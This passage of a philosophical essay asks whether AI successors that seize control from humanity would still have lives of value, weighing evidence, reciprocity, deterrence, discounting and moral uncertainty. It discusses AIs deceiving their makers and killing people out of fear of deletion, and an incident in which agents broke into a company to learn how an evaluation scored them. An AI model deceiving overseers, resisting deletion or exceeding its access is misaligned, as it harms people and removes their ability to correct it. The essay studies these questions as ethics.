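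Their method assumes that the right kind of computation could be enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) doubts this, arguing in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If he is right, successors running on ordinary computers might process information just as we do and feel nothing.

Shiller, whose earlier paper argued for replacing humanity, has since studied AI consciousness with others at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Their *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines many views of consciousness, giving each some weight, and finds that the evidence is against the language models of 2024 being conscious. That evidence isn't decisive, and is much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in simpler AI systems.

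Asking AIs whether they have feelings doesn't help much, because a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to get around this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activity that a concept produced inside a model, added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. They evidently have limited access to their own states, but a system could have such access without feeling anything.

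An AI may not need to be conscious to have welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI wellbeing* that some AI systems that plan and act already have beliefs and desires, and that on several leading theories this is enough for their lives to go well or badly. For a person who found this convincing, the betrayal itself would be a reason to think that the AIs have welfare, because it would require them to want something for a long time and to plan around what people believed. The betrayal would also make it less likely that they would build anything good.

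### What the betrayal adds

One commenter in the debate with Barnett gives two reasons why a takeover should lower our expectations of the AIs. First, people will train AIs to be kind, but also to obey and not to disempower humanity. If AIs take over anyway, people evidently had less control over the AIs' values than they had hoped, so the training in kindness is less likely to have worked. Second, a takeover is more likely to succeed if the AIs are willing to lie, steal and kill, so the AIs that succeed will tend to have few scruples. The first reason would apply even to a takeover that harmed nobody.

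We can estimate the effect by supposing there are three kinds of AI. Caring AIs would create a civilisation full of good lives. Narrow AIs would pursue some limited goal and create a few good lives along the way. Barren AIs would create none. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Kind of AI | Good life-years that follow | Probability before the betrayal | Chance that such AIs betray people | Probability after the betrayal |
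|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 10¹⁷ | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Narrow | 10¹⁵ | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Barren | 0 | 30% | 40% | 60% |

The last column is each kind's earlier probability multiplied by its chance of betraying people. The results are 2, 6 and 12 per cent, which add up to a 20 per cent chance of betrayal. Caring AIs account for 2 of those 20 percentage points, so after a betrayal the probability that the AIs are caring is 10 per cent.

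The betrayal lowers the expected value of a future run by these AIs from about 4.03 × 10¹⁶ good life-years to about 1.03 × 10¹⁶. The woman living through the takeover should expect roughly a quarter of what she expected before, which is still about ten times the value of Continued.

Her figure would be lower if she thought caring AIs were less likely to betray anyone. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected value falls to that of Continued if caring AIs would betray people in about one in 330 cases. It falls to zero only if neither caring nor narrow AIs would ever betray people, and she could hardly be certain of that.

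The possibility of widespread suffering could matter more. Suppose that a fifth of the barren futures are full of misery, each as bad as 10¹⁷ good life-years are good. The expected value after the betrayal is then about −1.7 × 10¹⁵, and she should prefer Empty. So the argument from evidence can make an AI-run future look worse than nothing, but it would make that future look worth exactly zero only by coincidence.

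The argument is also useful only when we lack better evidence. If she could watch the successors for a century and saw that they had friends and enjoyed their work, she would learn little more about how well they lived from how they came to power. So the argument doesn't count against Betrayal as we have defined it, because we already know how its successors live.

AIs that took no part in the betrayal don't inherit guilt for it, but it can still be evidence about their values. The betrayers decide what the next generation will be like, so if they have bad values, later AIs may well have them too.

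### Why AIs might betray people

The chances in the table depend on what would lead AIs to betray people. The most obvious explanation is that they have bad goals. They may want a world that leaves no room for people, or not care what happens to anyone else. A betrayal for this reason would be strong evidence that the future will be bleak.

AIs might also betray humanity out of fear. An AI that expects people to delete it may decide to strike first, much as a prisoner may kill a guard to escape execution and later make a good neighbour. If people routinely deleted AIs against their will, even caring AIs might betray humanity 20 per cent of the time. In the example above, the betrayal would then lower the expected value by less than a quarter, to about 3.1 × 10¹⁶. But most of the 8 billion people killed in Betrayal could never have deleted an AI, and many would be children. AIs that killed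 them all out of fear would still have shown that they cared very little about others.

An AI might also betray people while concentrating on a narrow task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged the following month that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how an evaluation was scoring them. An AI with such a motive needn't bear anyone ill will. But if it removed humanity to finish a task, it might have no plans for the universe except more of the same task, like Christiano's automated PepsiCo. We might blame such an AI less than a frightened one and still expect less from the civilisation it built.

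*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* suggests that AIs with excellent values could still have reasons to seek power, for instance because they cared about human welfare and power would help them promote it. This might explain why AIs would deceive their makers and take control, but not why they would then kill the people they were supposed to be helping, as they do in Betrayal.

If developers betray humanity, the betrayal is direct evidence about the developers' values. It is evidence about the AIs only to the extent that the developers chose the AIs' values or the AIs knowingly helped with the betrayal.

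### Christiano's argument from reciprocity

A person who expects the successors to live well might still refuse to value their future, because they gave no weight to hers. An argument about reciprocity in Christiano's 2018 essay seems to support her, although he used it to show that some unaligned AIs would be worth handing the world to.

He starts from the golden rule. He would be uncomfortable if the people of Earth cheated the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons he would be if one country cheated another. An unaligned AI may be like an alien civilisation that exists only if we let it. He then offers a stranger argument, which he calls "completely insane".

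1. Any civilisation that reaches our stage may risk extinction when it builds AI. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent.
2. It could avoid that risk by simulating a planet until intelligent life evolves there, and then giving the simulated civilisation control of the real world. Those minds would already run on computers, so they could think as fast as any AI they built and would have less to fear from it.
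3. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and get another from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thinks that this exchange would be much better for everyone than a 10 per cent risk of extinction.
4. But a selfish civilisation could accept a new world without giving up its old one. Simulators should therefore test the minds they create, and hand over only to those that would have done the same in their place.
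5. Generous civilisations would then exchange worlds with each other, while selfish ones would face the risk of extinction alone.
6. No civilisation can be sure that it isn't in a simulation, taking the test. So even a self-interested one has a reason to be generous.

Under this scheme, civilisations do better if each values successors that would have done the same for others, and AIs that betrayed humanity don't meet that condition. A simulator would most want to exclude AIs that behaved well while people could still stop them and then took everything. Such AIs are also the hardest to detect, and Christiano notes that his argument depends on whether a civilisation can look generous and then defect.

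A critic thought that predicting an alien society well enough to judge its generosity might be about as hard as aligning an AI. The critic also pointed out that the recipient has to be selective too, because handing over to a civilisation that would hand over its world to anybody is equivalent to handing over to one picked at random. Christiano replied that simulators could run the same society under many conditions and even ask some of its members for help understanding it.

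If the scheme works, it gives people a good reason to refuse control to AIs they expect to be treacherous, but less clearly a reason to think those AIs' lives are worthless. Another commenter asked Christiano whether his golden rule was about what to value or how to act, and worried that Christiano might count the same intuition twice. Christiano answered that the intuition comes before any such distinction, but accepted that if decision theory explained the intuition, the intuition would provide less evidence about what to value.

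Reciprocity does not easily justify giving the successors zero value. A shopkeeper can sensibly refuse credit to a man who never pays his debts, but it would be strange for her to think that his toothache no longer mattered. Similarly, a betrayer that fails Christiano's test loses its claim to people's trust, but nothing in his six steps shows that its happiness loses its value.

The test depends on what a civilisation would do if it had to choose between keeping its world and trusting somebody else with it. Later generations might even pass, since the distant descendants of treacherous AIs could be generous enough to hand their world over, just as the descendants of pirates can be honest.

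### Morality as a pact among its members

A commenter on another of Barnett's posts gives reciprocity a larger role. The commenter says that a group invents a moral code for its own benefit, and that a good code is usually one each member would have signed voluntarily at some point in the past. For example, someone who doesn't yet know whether she will be rich or poor has good reason to promise to share, because money is worth much more to her if she is poor. The commenter accused Barnett of defending a morality towards AIs that benefits nobody who now exists.

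Barnett replied that giving AIs legal rights would probably benefit people alive today. He also argued that if the pact can include beings who don't exist yet, future AIs are better candidates than future humans, because they will probably be far more powerful and so more useful as allies. He added that he doesn't believe morality comes from such agreements. He sees morality as an expression of what he wants for the world.

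His reply shows that a pact needn't be limited to one species. But a powerful ally is useful only if it keeps its word, so the argument only supports including trustworthy AIs. As long as neither side knows which will end up stronger, humans and AIs could both gain by promising that the stronger will spare the weaker. AIs that kill everyone have either broken that promise or refused to make it.

The commenter expects very advanced minds to have little need to fight, because they could prove to each other who would win and then settle. If so, the AIs in Betrayal could have settled with humanity instead. They would have lost less that way, and the outcome would have been far better for their victims.

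The pact theory therefore gives people a clear reason to treat the betrayers as enemies, but it doesn't easily support the claim that nothing in their lives matters. Cows and newborn babies can't make a pact, yet most of us think their pain matters. The innocent successors who come later never broke any promise, and many of them might gladly have made one.

### Could a verdict of zero prevent a betrayal?

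Perhaps people should give the successors zero value because doing so would make a betrayal less likely. This would work only if the judgment influenced someone who could cause or prevent a betrayal.

AIs that planned to kill everyone would have little reason to fear being judged worthless by their victims. That judgement might influence AIs that had absorbed it from human writing, or that wanted to live in a civilisation others could respect. It might influence developers more, because someone who believes a takeover would leave a flourishing civilisation may take less care to prevent one than someone who believes it would leave nothing of value.

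Suppose people announced in advance that the last human survivor of a betrayal would have a switch that shuts down all the successors, and that she would use it. AIs that believed this threat would have a strong reason not to betray humanity. But if the threat failed to deter them, she would have to kill an entire civilisation, including AIs that had done nothing wrong, when it was too late to save anyone.

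The philosopher Gregory Kavka analysed threats like this in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), with nuclear weapons in mind. In his cases, sincerely intending to retaliate would probably prevent a terrible attack, but actually retaliating would kill many innocent people and achieve nothing. He concluded that it could be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He also thought that a rational and good person couldn't form it, because she would know she had compelling reasons not to follow through. To protect everyone, she might first have to corrupt herself by becoming someone willing to retaliate.

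In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka removed the moral element. In his example, a billionaire will give you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and you don't have to drink it to keep the money. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you could intend to.

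Believing that the successors are worthless would help with both problems. The last survivor could easily intend to use the switch if she thought it would destroy nothing of value. So people who want their threat to be credible have a motive to adopt the zero-value view, whether or not it is true. Pretending to hold it might not be enough, since AIs that had read everything people wrote on the subject, including their doubts, could probably tell they were bluffing.

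From an impartial standpoint, the threat is a very bad bet. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of Betrayal without the threat, and that AIs who don't betray people will wait for Gift. At most, the threat would remove that 10 per cent risk to the 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years of living people, which is worth 3.2 × 10¹⁰ life-years in expectation. If it fails, 10¹⁷ life-years are lost. The threat is therefore worth making only if its chance of failing is below about one in three million. Someone who accepts a larger risk must already give the successors very little weight, so she can't use the threat's benefits to justify doing so.

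Rewards might work better. Greenblatt suggests promising to pay AIs for their work if it later turns out that they never, or only rarely, worked against people. A foundation run by committed advocates of AI rights could hold shares in an AI company on the AIs' behalf and spend the proceeds on what the AIs want. He says people would also need safeguards strong enough to give them some bargaining power, and the AIs would have to believe the promise. To make it more believable, he suggests discussing the plan early and often on the internet, where AIs will read about it. Such a reward gives an AI something to lose by betraying people. If people said that AI successors would be worthless whatever they did, loyal AIs would have no more to hope for than treacherous ones.

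### Useful attitudes and correct ones

Even if giving the successors zero value prevented betrayals, it wouldn't follow that the successors had no value. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem, a name that comes from Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *The Strike of the Demon* (2004). If a demon will torture you unless you admire him, you have a powerful reason to want to admire him, and you should probably take a pill that would make you do so. But the threat doesn't make him admirable. To show that he is, you would have to point to a quality of his, such as courage.

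Deterrence gives people the same kind of reason. If everyone despised the successors, that might help deter AIs in the 21st century from betraying humanity, but it wouldn't show that the successors' lives are worthless. To show that, we would have to point to something about those lives or their history.

The benefits of a policy, by contrast, are the right kind of reason for adopting it. People could commit themselves never to surrender to treacherous AIs in return for a promise of happy successors, just as they could commit themselves never to pay ransoms. This is the as-if claim, and deterrence can support it without anyone having to believe something false.

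The distinction matters even to someone who thinks that value depends on what people care about. She might reply that she is free to care about whatever she finds it useful to care about, but what she cares about can still differ from what is useful. Suppose that the betrayal has already happened, nothing is left to deter, and she could spare every successor a week of agony each year with one keystroke. If she pressed the key for their sake, that would show she already cared about them.

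## Discounts, caps and shares

Anyone who would press the key for the successors' sake gives the successors' lives some weight, but may still want that weight to be small enough for Continued to rank above Betrayal. The simplest method is a constant discount, which counts each human life-year as 1 and each successor life-year as a fixed number *w* between 0 and 1.

Continued is then worth 10¹⁵ + 3.2 × 10¹¹, and Betrayal is worth *w* × 10¹⁷. She prefers Continued if

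*w* × 10¹⁷ < 10¹⁵ + 3.2 × 10¹¹

Dividing both sides by 10¹⁷ gives a threshold for *w* of about 0.01. Someone who counts only people now alive leaves out the 10¹⁵ life-years of their descendants, so her *w* must be below 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 310,000.

Both thresholds equal the human total divided by the successor total, so they shrink as the successors multiply.

| Successor life-years | *w* must be below this if all human years count | *w* must be below this if only living people count |
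|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.01 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The last row has a quadrillion successor years for every human year. Nick Bostrom once estimated that digital minds could outnumber humans by that much. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog repeats the estimate in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) but advises readers not to take it too literally.

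The shrinking thresholds help to explain why some people move from giving successors less value to giving them none. Suppose a woman is certain that no number of happy successors could make up for losing humanity. If there will be 10¹⁷ successor years, a weight of 0.001 is low enough. If the forecast rises to 10²⁰, she has to cut the weight to below 0.00001, although she has learned nothing new about what any successor's life is like. The only constant weight that fits her view under every forecast is zero.

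A constant discount also treats successors the same whether or not they betrayed humanity. If *w* is below 0.01 for all of them, Continued beats Gift as well as Betrayal.

### How large a discount a relationship can justify

Loyalty to humanity may be a reason to count successors for less, but it doesn't determine how much less. A debate about later generations of humans offers some guidance. Economists use 𝛿 for the yearly rate at which they reduce the weight of people's welfare merely because it comes later. In work on climate policy, William Nordhaus set 𝛿 at 1.5 per cent. Nicholas Stern allowed only 0.1 per cent, to cover the risk that humanity will go extinct. At Nordhaus's rate, a year of life about 310 years from now would count for less than 0.01 of a year of life today, and one about 850 years from now for less than 3.2 millionths.

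Mogensen argues in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* that kinship can justify some discounting. People may care more about their children than their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than remote descendants. But this partiality is added to the concern we owe everybody. It can shrink to zero, leaving a distant descendant with the same claim as a stranger alive today, but it can't make her claim weaker than the stranger's.

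At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, a person living 500 years from now would have a weight of 1/1,710. To accept that, we would have to value a benefit to one of ourselves above the same benefit to each of 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen considers this excessive clan loyalty, and finds it plausible that the weight should never fall below 1/500.

He does accept that parents may favour their children very strongly. A father who buys his daughter an expensive present could have bought a cheap one and given the difference to children in extreme poverty. In effect, the father weights her welfare at hundreds or thousands of times theirs. Most people think this is permissible but not required, so a person who discounts the successors this steeply can't criticise others for discounting them less.

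If the successors get a stranger's weight of 1/500, Betrayal is worth 2 × 10¹⁴ life-years, a fifth of Continued. This seems to support partiality, but it gives everyone in Continued full weight. Kinship also fades among humans, and most of the 10¹⁵ life-years in Continued might belong to people whom Mogensen's argument would treat as little more than strangers. If they also get a weight of 1/500, Continued is worth only 2.3 × 10¹², and Betrayal is about 86 times better. To reverse that ranking, the successors' weight would have to be below about 1/43,000, far less than the 1/500 given to the most distant humans.

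One reply is that the relationship holds between humanity as a whole and its descendants. Mogensen defends a similar idea with an example in which two mothers can together save exactly two of three drowning people: one mother's son, the other's daughter and a stranger to both. Neither mother has any reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Humanity may likewise have reasons of partiality that no individual has, and Mogensen lists the risks from AI among the problems this could apply to.

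This reply lets humanity favour its own remote descendants, but it doesn't remove the floor. Mogensen points out that there could have been living humans outside the world community, such as on other planets, and that none exist only by chance. Humanity should therefore not discount its descendants more steeply than it would discount such strangers. An opponent of the successors could object that AIs are not human, but she would then need to explain why being human matters so much, and the strength of family ties doesn't explain that.

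She might also say that a betrayer counts for less than a stranger. Someone may reasonably do less for a friend who robbed them than for a passer-by. This could justify giving less weight to the AIs that carried out the betrayal, but later generations never had any dealings with her.

A discount based directly on time leads to a similar floor. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the view that we have stronger duties to people who are nearer to us in time. He imagines someone in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles, one that will kill 5,000 people in five days and one that will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people he has asked would save the 5,000. But he argues that discounting is plausible only if the weight given to later people levels off above zero.

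Lloyd also reports a survey in which the median respondent thought saving 324 lives a century from now was as good as saving 100 now. That gives a future life a weight of about 0.31, far above the 0.01 needed to put Continued ahead. And however low the floor is, a large enough population will make up for it, as Mogensen acknowledges.

### A limit on what the successors can add

A person can avoid lowering the weight again and again if she gives up the assumption that it is constant. Suppose that successors add value, but that their total contribution can never exceed a cap, *C*. If *N* is the number of good successor life-years, one formula with this property is

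value of the successors = *C* × *N* / (*N* + *C*)

When there are few successors, the value is close to *N*, so each life-year counts almost fully. As *N* grows, the value approaches *C* but never reaches it. With a cap of 10¹⁴, the figures are as follows.

| Successor life-years | Their total value | Value of one more life-year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 9.9 × 10¹¹ | 0.98 |
| 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹³ | 0.25 |
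| 10¹⁷ | 9.99 × 10¹³ | 0.000001 |
| 10²⁰ | almost 10¹⁴ | 0.000000000001 |

Continued is at least ten times as good as Betrayal, no matter how many successors there are, and Betrayal is still much better than Empty. Someone who counts only living people could get the same ranking with a cap below 3.2 × 10¹¹.

Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, describe a similar formula that Hurka proposed in 1983. It multiplies people's average well-being by a function of population size that levels off towards a limit. Hurka's formula covers everyone, so it would limit the value of human descendants too. Anyone who applies a cap only to AIs has to explain why large numbers stop mattering for AIs but not for humans.

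The most serious drawback is indifference to large numbers. Suppose a disaster halves the successors' future, destroying 5 × 10¹⁶ good life-years. With the cap in the table, the loss counts as only about 10¹¹ life-years. That makes it no worse than taking 12.5 years from each of the 8 billion people alive today, although it destroys 500,000 times as many good life-years.

The cap also makes one being's importance depend on others who have nothing to do with her. A successor's extra year of happiness counts as almost a full year if her civilisation is small, but as a millionth of a year if 10¹⁷ successor life-years exist elsewhere. A doctor deciding whether to save her would have to know how many AIs live in distant galaxies.

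Suffering is a further problem for the cap. If the cap also applies to misery, it hardly matters beyond a certain point how many successors are in agony. If misery has no cap, 2 × 10¹⁴ miserable years would make Betrayal worse than Empty, even though the successors had 500 good years for each bad one.

### Living people first

Under strict priority, a person first compares how living people fare and considers everyone else only to break ties. Gift and Continued tie on the first comparison, as do Betrayal and Empty. Considering the successors then breaks both ties, so Gift ranks first and Betrayal ranks above Empty. Nobody has to choose a weight or a cap, and no number of successors can justify killing anyone.

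To rank Continued above Gift, she would have to give human descendants priority as well. Either version of the rule requires implausible sacrifices for tiny human gains. In the asteroid case, if shutting the bunker door would give one person a splinter, people would have to leave it open and give up 10¹⁷ good life-years.

She could give priority only to serious losses, such as more than a month of life. Then the successors' good could justify taking 29 days from all 8 billion people, but not 31 days from one of them. Risk is also a problem, because almost every important choice slightly changes somebody's chance of dying. If driving to the bunker carried a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, a rule that gave that risk absolute weight would forbid the drive.

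### Shares for humans and successors

A person could say that humans and AIs should each have their own share of the world, rather than that their welfare should be added together. Humans might keep a tenth of all resources, for example, however many AIs there were. If the AIs copied themselves a thousandfold, they would have to divide the same nine-tenths among more of them.

Shares of political influence could work in the same way. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if digital minds were given political rights, they would eventually make nearly all decisions, because they could be so numerous. Reserving a share of the votes for humans would prevent this.

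Fixed shares are easy to defend while the groups are similar in size, but harder as one group outgrows the other. If 8 billion humans held a tenth of all resources and 10¹⁵ successors held the rest, each human would have about 14,000 times as much as each successor. Setting shares in proportion to population would remove this inequality, but also most of the protection for humans.

A share is also a claim on a world the claimant lives in. Betrayal is an unfair division because humans get nothing, but that doesn't settle what the successors' lives are worth.

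### Being unsure which theory is right

Few people are certain about any of these views. Suppose a woman is 99 per cent confident that only living people count, but gives total utilitarianism a 1 per cent chance of being right. She could evaluate a future by multiplying its value under each theory by her confidence in that theory and adding the results. This requires a common scale, so suppose that a year of a living person's life has the same value under both theories.

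| Future | Value if only living people count | Value under total utilitarianism | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁵ + 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.03 × 10¹³ |
| Betrayal | 0 | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ |

Betrayal is about 97 times better, although she is almost sure it is worthless. It would still rank higher if she gave total utilitarianism only a 1 in 300,000 chance. The credence works much like a constant discount. If she gave her other 99 per cent to a view that counts all human life-years and no successor ones, Continued and Betrayal would be almost exactly equal, as they are when *w* is 0.01.

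Greaves and Ord show that this happens quite generally when populations are large. In one example, people can give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. On fairly modest assumptions about how long humanity would last, total utilitarianism favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it. A credence of about 1 per cent in total utilitarianism is therefore enough to tip the balance in favour of the sacrifice.

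One could take such results as proof that the method is wrong. Greaves and Ord agree that a tiny credence that setting cats on fire is good shouldn't govern anyone's behaviour. But they think an honest enquirer should probably give total utilitarianism and its close relatives at least 1 per cent, and they compare acting on that to insuring a house against an unlikely fire. They also point out that their own examples don't produce repugnant recommendations. That defence is much weaker for the ranking of Betrayal over Continued, which most people would find repugnant. They could, however, accept it as a ranking of outcomes and still refuse to bring Betrayal about.

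The common scale is also disputable. Suppose she rescales each theory so that the best of the four futures scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Continued then scores 1 on the view that counts only living people and about 0.01 on total utilitarianism, while Betrayal scores 0 on the first view and almost 1 on the second. Continued now scores higher overall, by about 0.99 to 0.01. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct way to compare theories.

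In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop a method, which they credit to Bostrom, that gives high-stakes theories less power. A person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. If she has 1% confidence in total utilitarianism, it gets one delegate out of 100, and the other 99 represent living people. The utilitarian delegate has one vote whether 10¹⁷ or 10³⁰ successor life-years are at stake.

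Delegates bargain before they vote, and may propose new options. Newberry and Ord favour a system in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the only options were Continued and Betrayal and nobody made a deal, Betrayal would have a 1 per cent chance of winning. To avoid that risk, the 99 delegates who favour Continued might offer to create some AI successors alongside humans in return for the utilitarian's vote. If Gift were possible, all 100 could support it, because it is as good as Continued for living people and best of all for the utilitarian.

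Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the simpler idea that when two moral theories recommend different charities, a donor should divide her money in proportion to her confidence in each theory. They find this attractive for donations but see that it fails when a choice is all or nothing. Someone who is 10 per cent confident that she ought to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others must either push him or not. Likewise, a developer who is 10 per cent confident that AIs should replace humanity can't betray people in proportion to that confidence.

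Dividing resources can also be wasteful. A donor torn between a theory that favors creating more people and one that favors creating fewer might give half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, so that the effects cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that she should instead treat the theories like people who bargain knowing one another's aims. In this example, the bargain could be to fund a charity that supplies mosquito nets, which is good, though not best, under both theories. They say this avoids comparing stakes between theories, and so prevents extreme theories from dominating.

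Bargaining and the parliament are both ways for a person to decide what to do when she is unsure what is valuable. She can use them to justify resisting Betrayal, but not to determine how much Betrayal is worth.

### Nearby space and distant space

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a bargain between ordinary human values and the impartial pursuit of value. Present human values would govern the region around us, perhaps the solar system, and morally reflective AIs would use the rest of the universe to create as much value as possible. The boundary could be much further out, even a billion light years away.

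The bargain is attractive because the two sides mostly want different things. Few people have plans for remote galaxies, which would take a very long time to reach, but an impartial utilitarian cares greatly about them because they contain nearly all the resources. If the nearby region could support everyone in Continued and the distant region could support the successors in Gift, the total would be 10¹⁷ + 10¹⁵ + 3.2 × 10¹¹, more than in any of the four futures.

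People care about some things no matter how far away they happen. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people would object to giant torture chambers at any distance, and that many might be horrified if the best use of distant space were to fill it with vast numbers of lives barely worth living.

The proposal assumes that people voluntarily hand over to AIs they have tested. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence beforehand that the AIs aren't scheming. Treacherous AIs could also agree to leave the solar system alone, but people would have little reason to believe them. In Betrayal, no human is left to receive the nearby region, so the successors can't defend their position by citing a bargain they made impossible.

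The proposal is still a problem for someone who gives Betrayal zero value. Suppose she would gladly have let AIs fill the distant galaxies with happy minds in exchange for a secure human region. She then seems to think those minds would be worth having, or at least that their existence would be no great loss to her. But the same minds may live in the same galaxies in Betrayal.

The comparison also shows that such a betrayal might gain the AIs little. If they could have had the distant region by agreement, killing everyone gained them at most the small part that humans wanted to keep.

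### From consent to deceit

AIs could take over in many ways that fall between a handover everyone approves and an outright betrayal. In the following cases, the same successors live the same 10¹⁷ good life-years. People alive today live out their lives in every case except Betrayal.

| Case | How the successors gain control |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | Everyone alive understands the handover and agrees to it |
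| Majority | Nine people in ten agree, and the rest are outvoted |
| Minority | A few governments agree on behalf of a tenth of humanity, and nobody asks the others |
| Drift | Nobody decides, but people pass one task after another to AIs until they can't take control back |
| Silence | The same thing happens, but the AIs see where it is leading and don't mention it |
| Deceit | The AIs lie about how much they control until it is too late to stop them |
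| Betrayal | The AIs lie in the same way and then kill everyone |

A person who gives Unanimity its full value and Betrayal none must think that the value falls somewhere in between. If it falls suddenly, the step from Silence to Deceit is a natural place, because people who have been lied to can't give real consent. But the only difference between those two cases might be that an AI gave a false answer to a question that, in Silence, nobody asked. Living people and the successors fare equally well in both cases. It is hard to believe that one false answer could remove all the value of 10¹⁷ good life-years.

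The step from Deceit to Betrayal is much larger for the people who die. But if the successors' lives lose all their value at that step, they lose it because of the killing, and deceit without killing leaves that value intact. Subtracting the victims' lost years, or a fixed penalty for the wrong, also doesn't explain why the remaining value should be exactly zero.

The value could instead fall by degrees, for example in proportion to the share of living people who refuse. Each of the 8 billion people would then control the value of 12.5 million successor life-years, so one refusal would remove the value of over 300,000 times as many good years as the person who refuses has left to live. Yet the rule is also lenient. If only 2 per cent of people agreed, the successors' lives would still be worth 2 × 10¹⁵, about twice as much as Continued.

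A steeper decline avoids that result. If the successors' value falls to a tenth at each step down the table, it is 10¹⁶ in Majority, 10¹⁴ in Drift and 10¹¹ in Betrayal. Betrayal is then worth less than the remaining lives of the people now alive. But in Majority, one dissenter in ten removes nine-tenths of the value, and Drift is worth about a tenth of Continued, although nobody in it lied to or killed anyone. Dividing by ten also never produces zero, so a large enough number of successors would again put Betrayal ahead.

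The person may reply that she doesn't have to say exactly where in the table the value disappears. Some men are clearly bald, even though no particular number of hairs separates bald men from others. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that the top and bottom rows must have the same value because the steps between them are small. But she still has to say what sort of difference lowers the value, since the successors' lives are the same in every row.

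Consent and honesty clearly affect whether taking control is permissible, and can change the answer abruptly. But a wrong in how the successors came to power need not make their lives less valuable, just as deceiving the sperm donor need not make his child's life less valuable.
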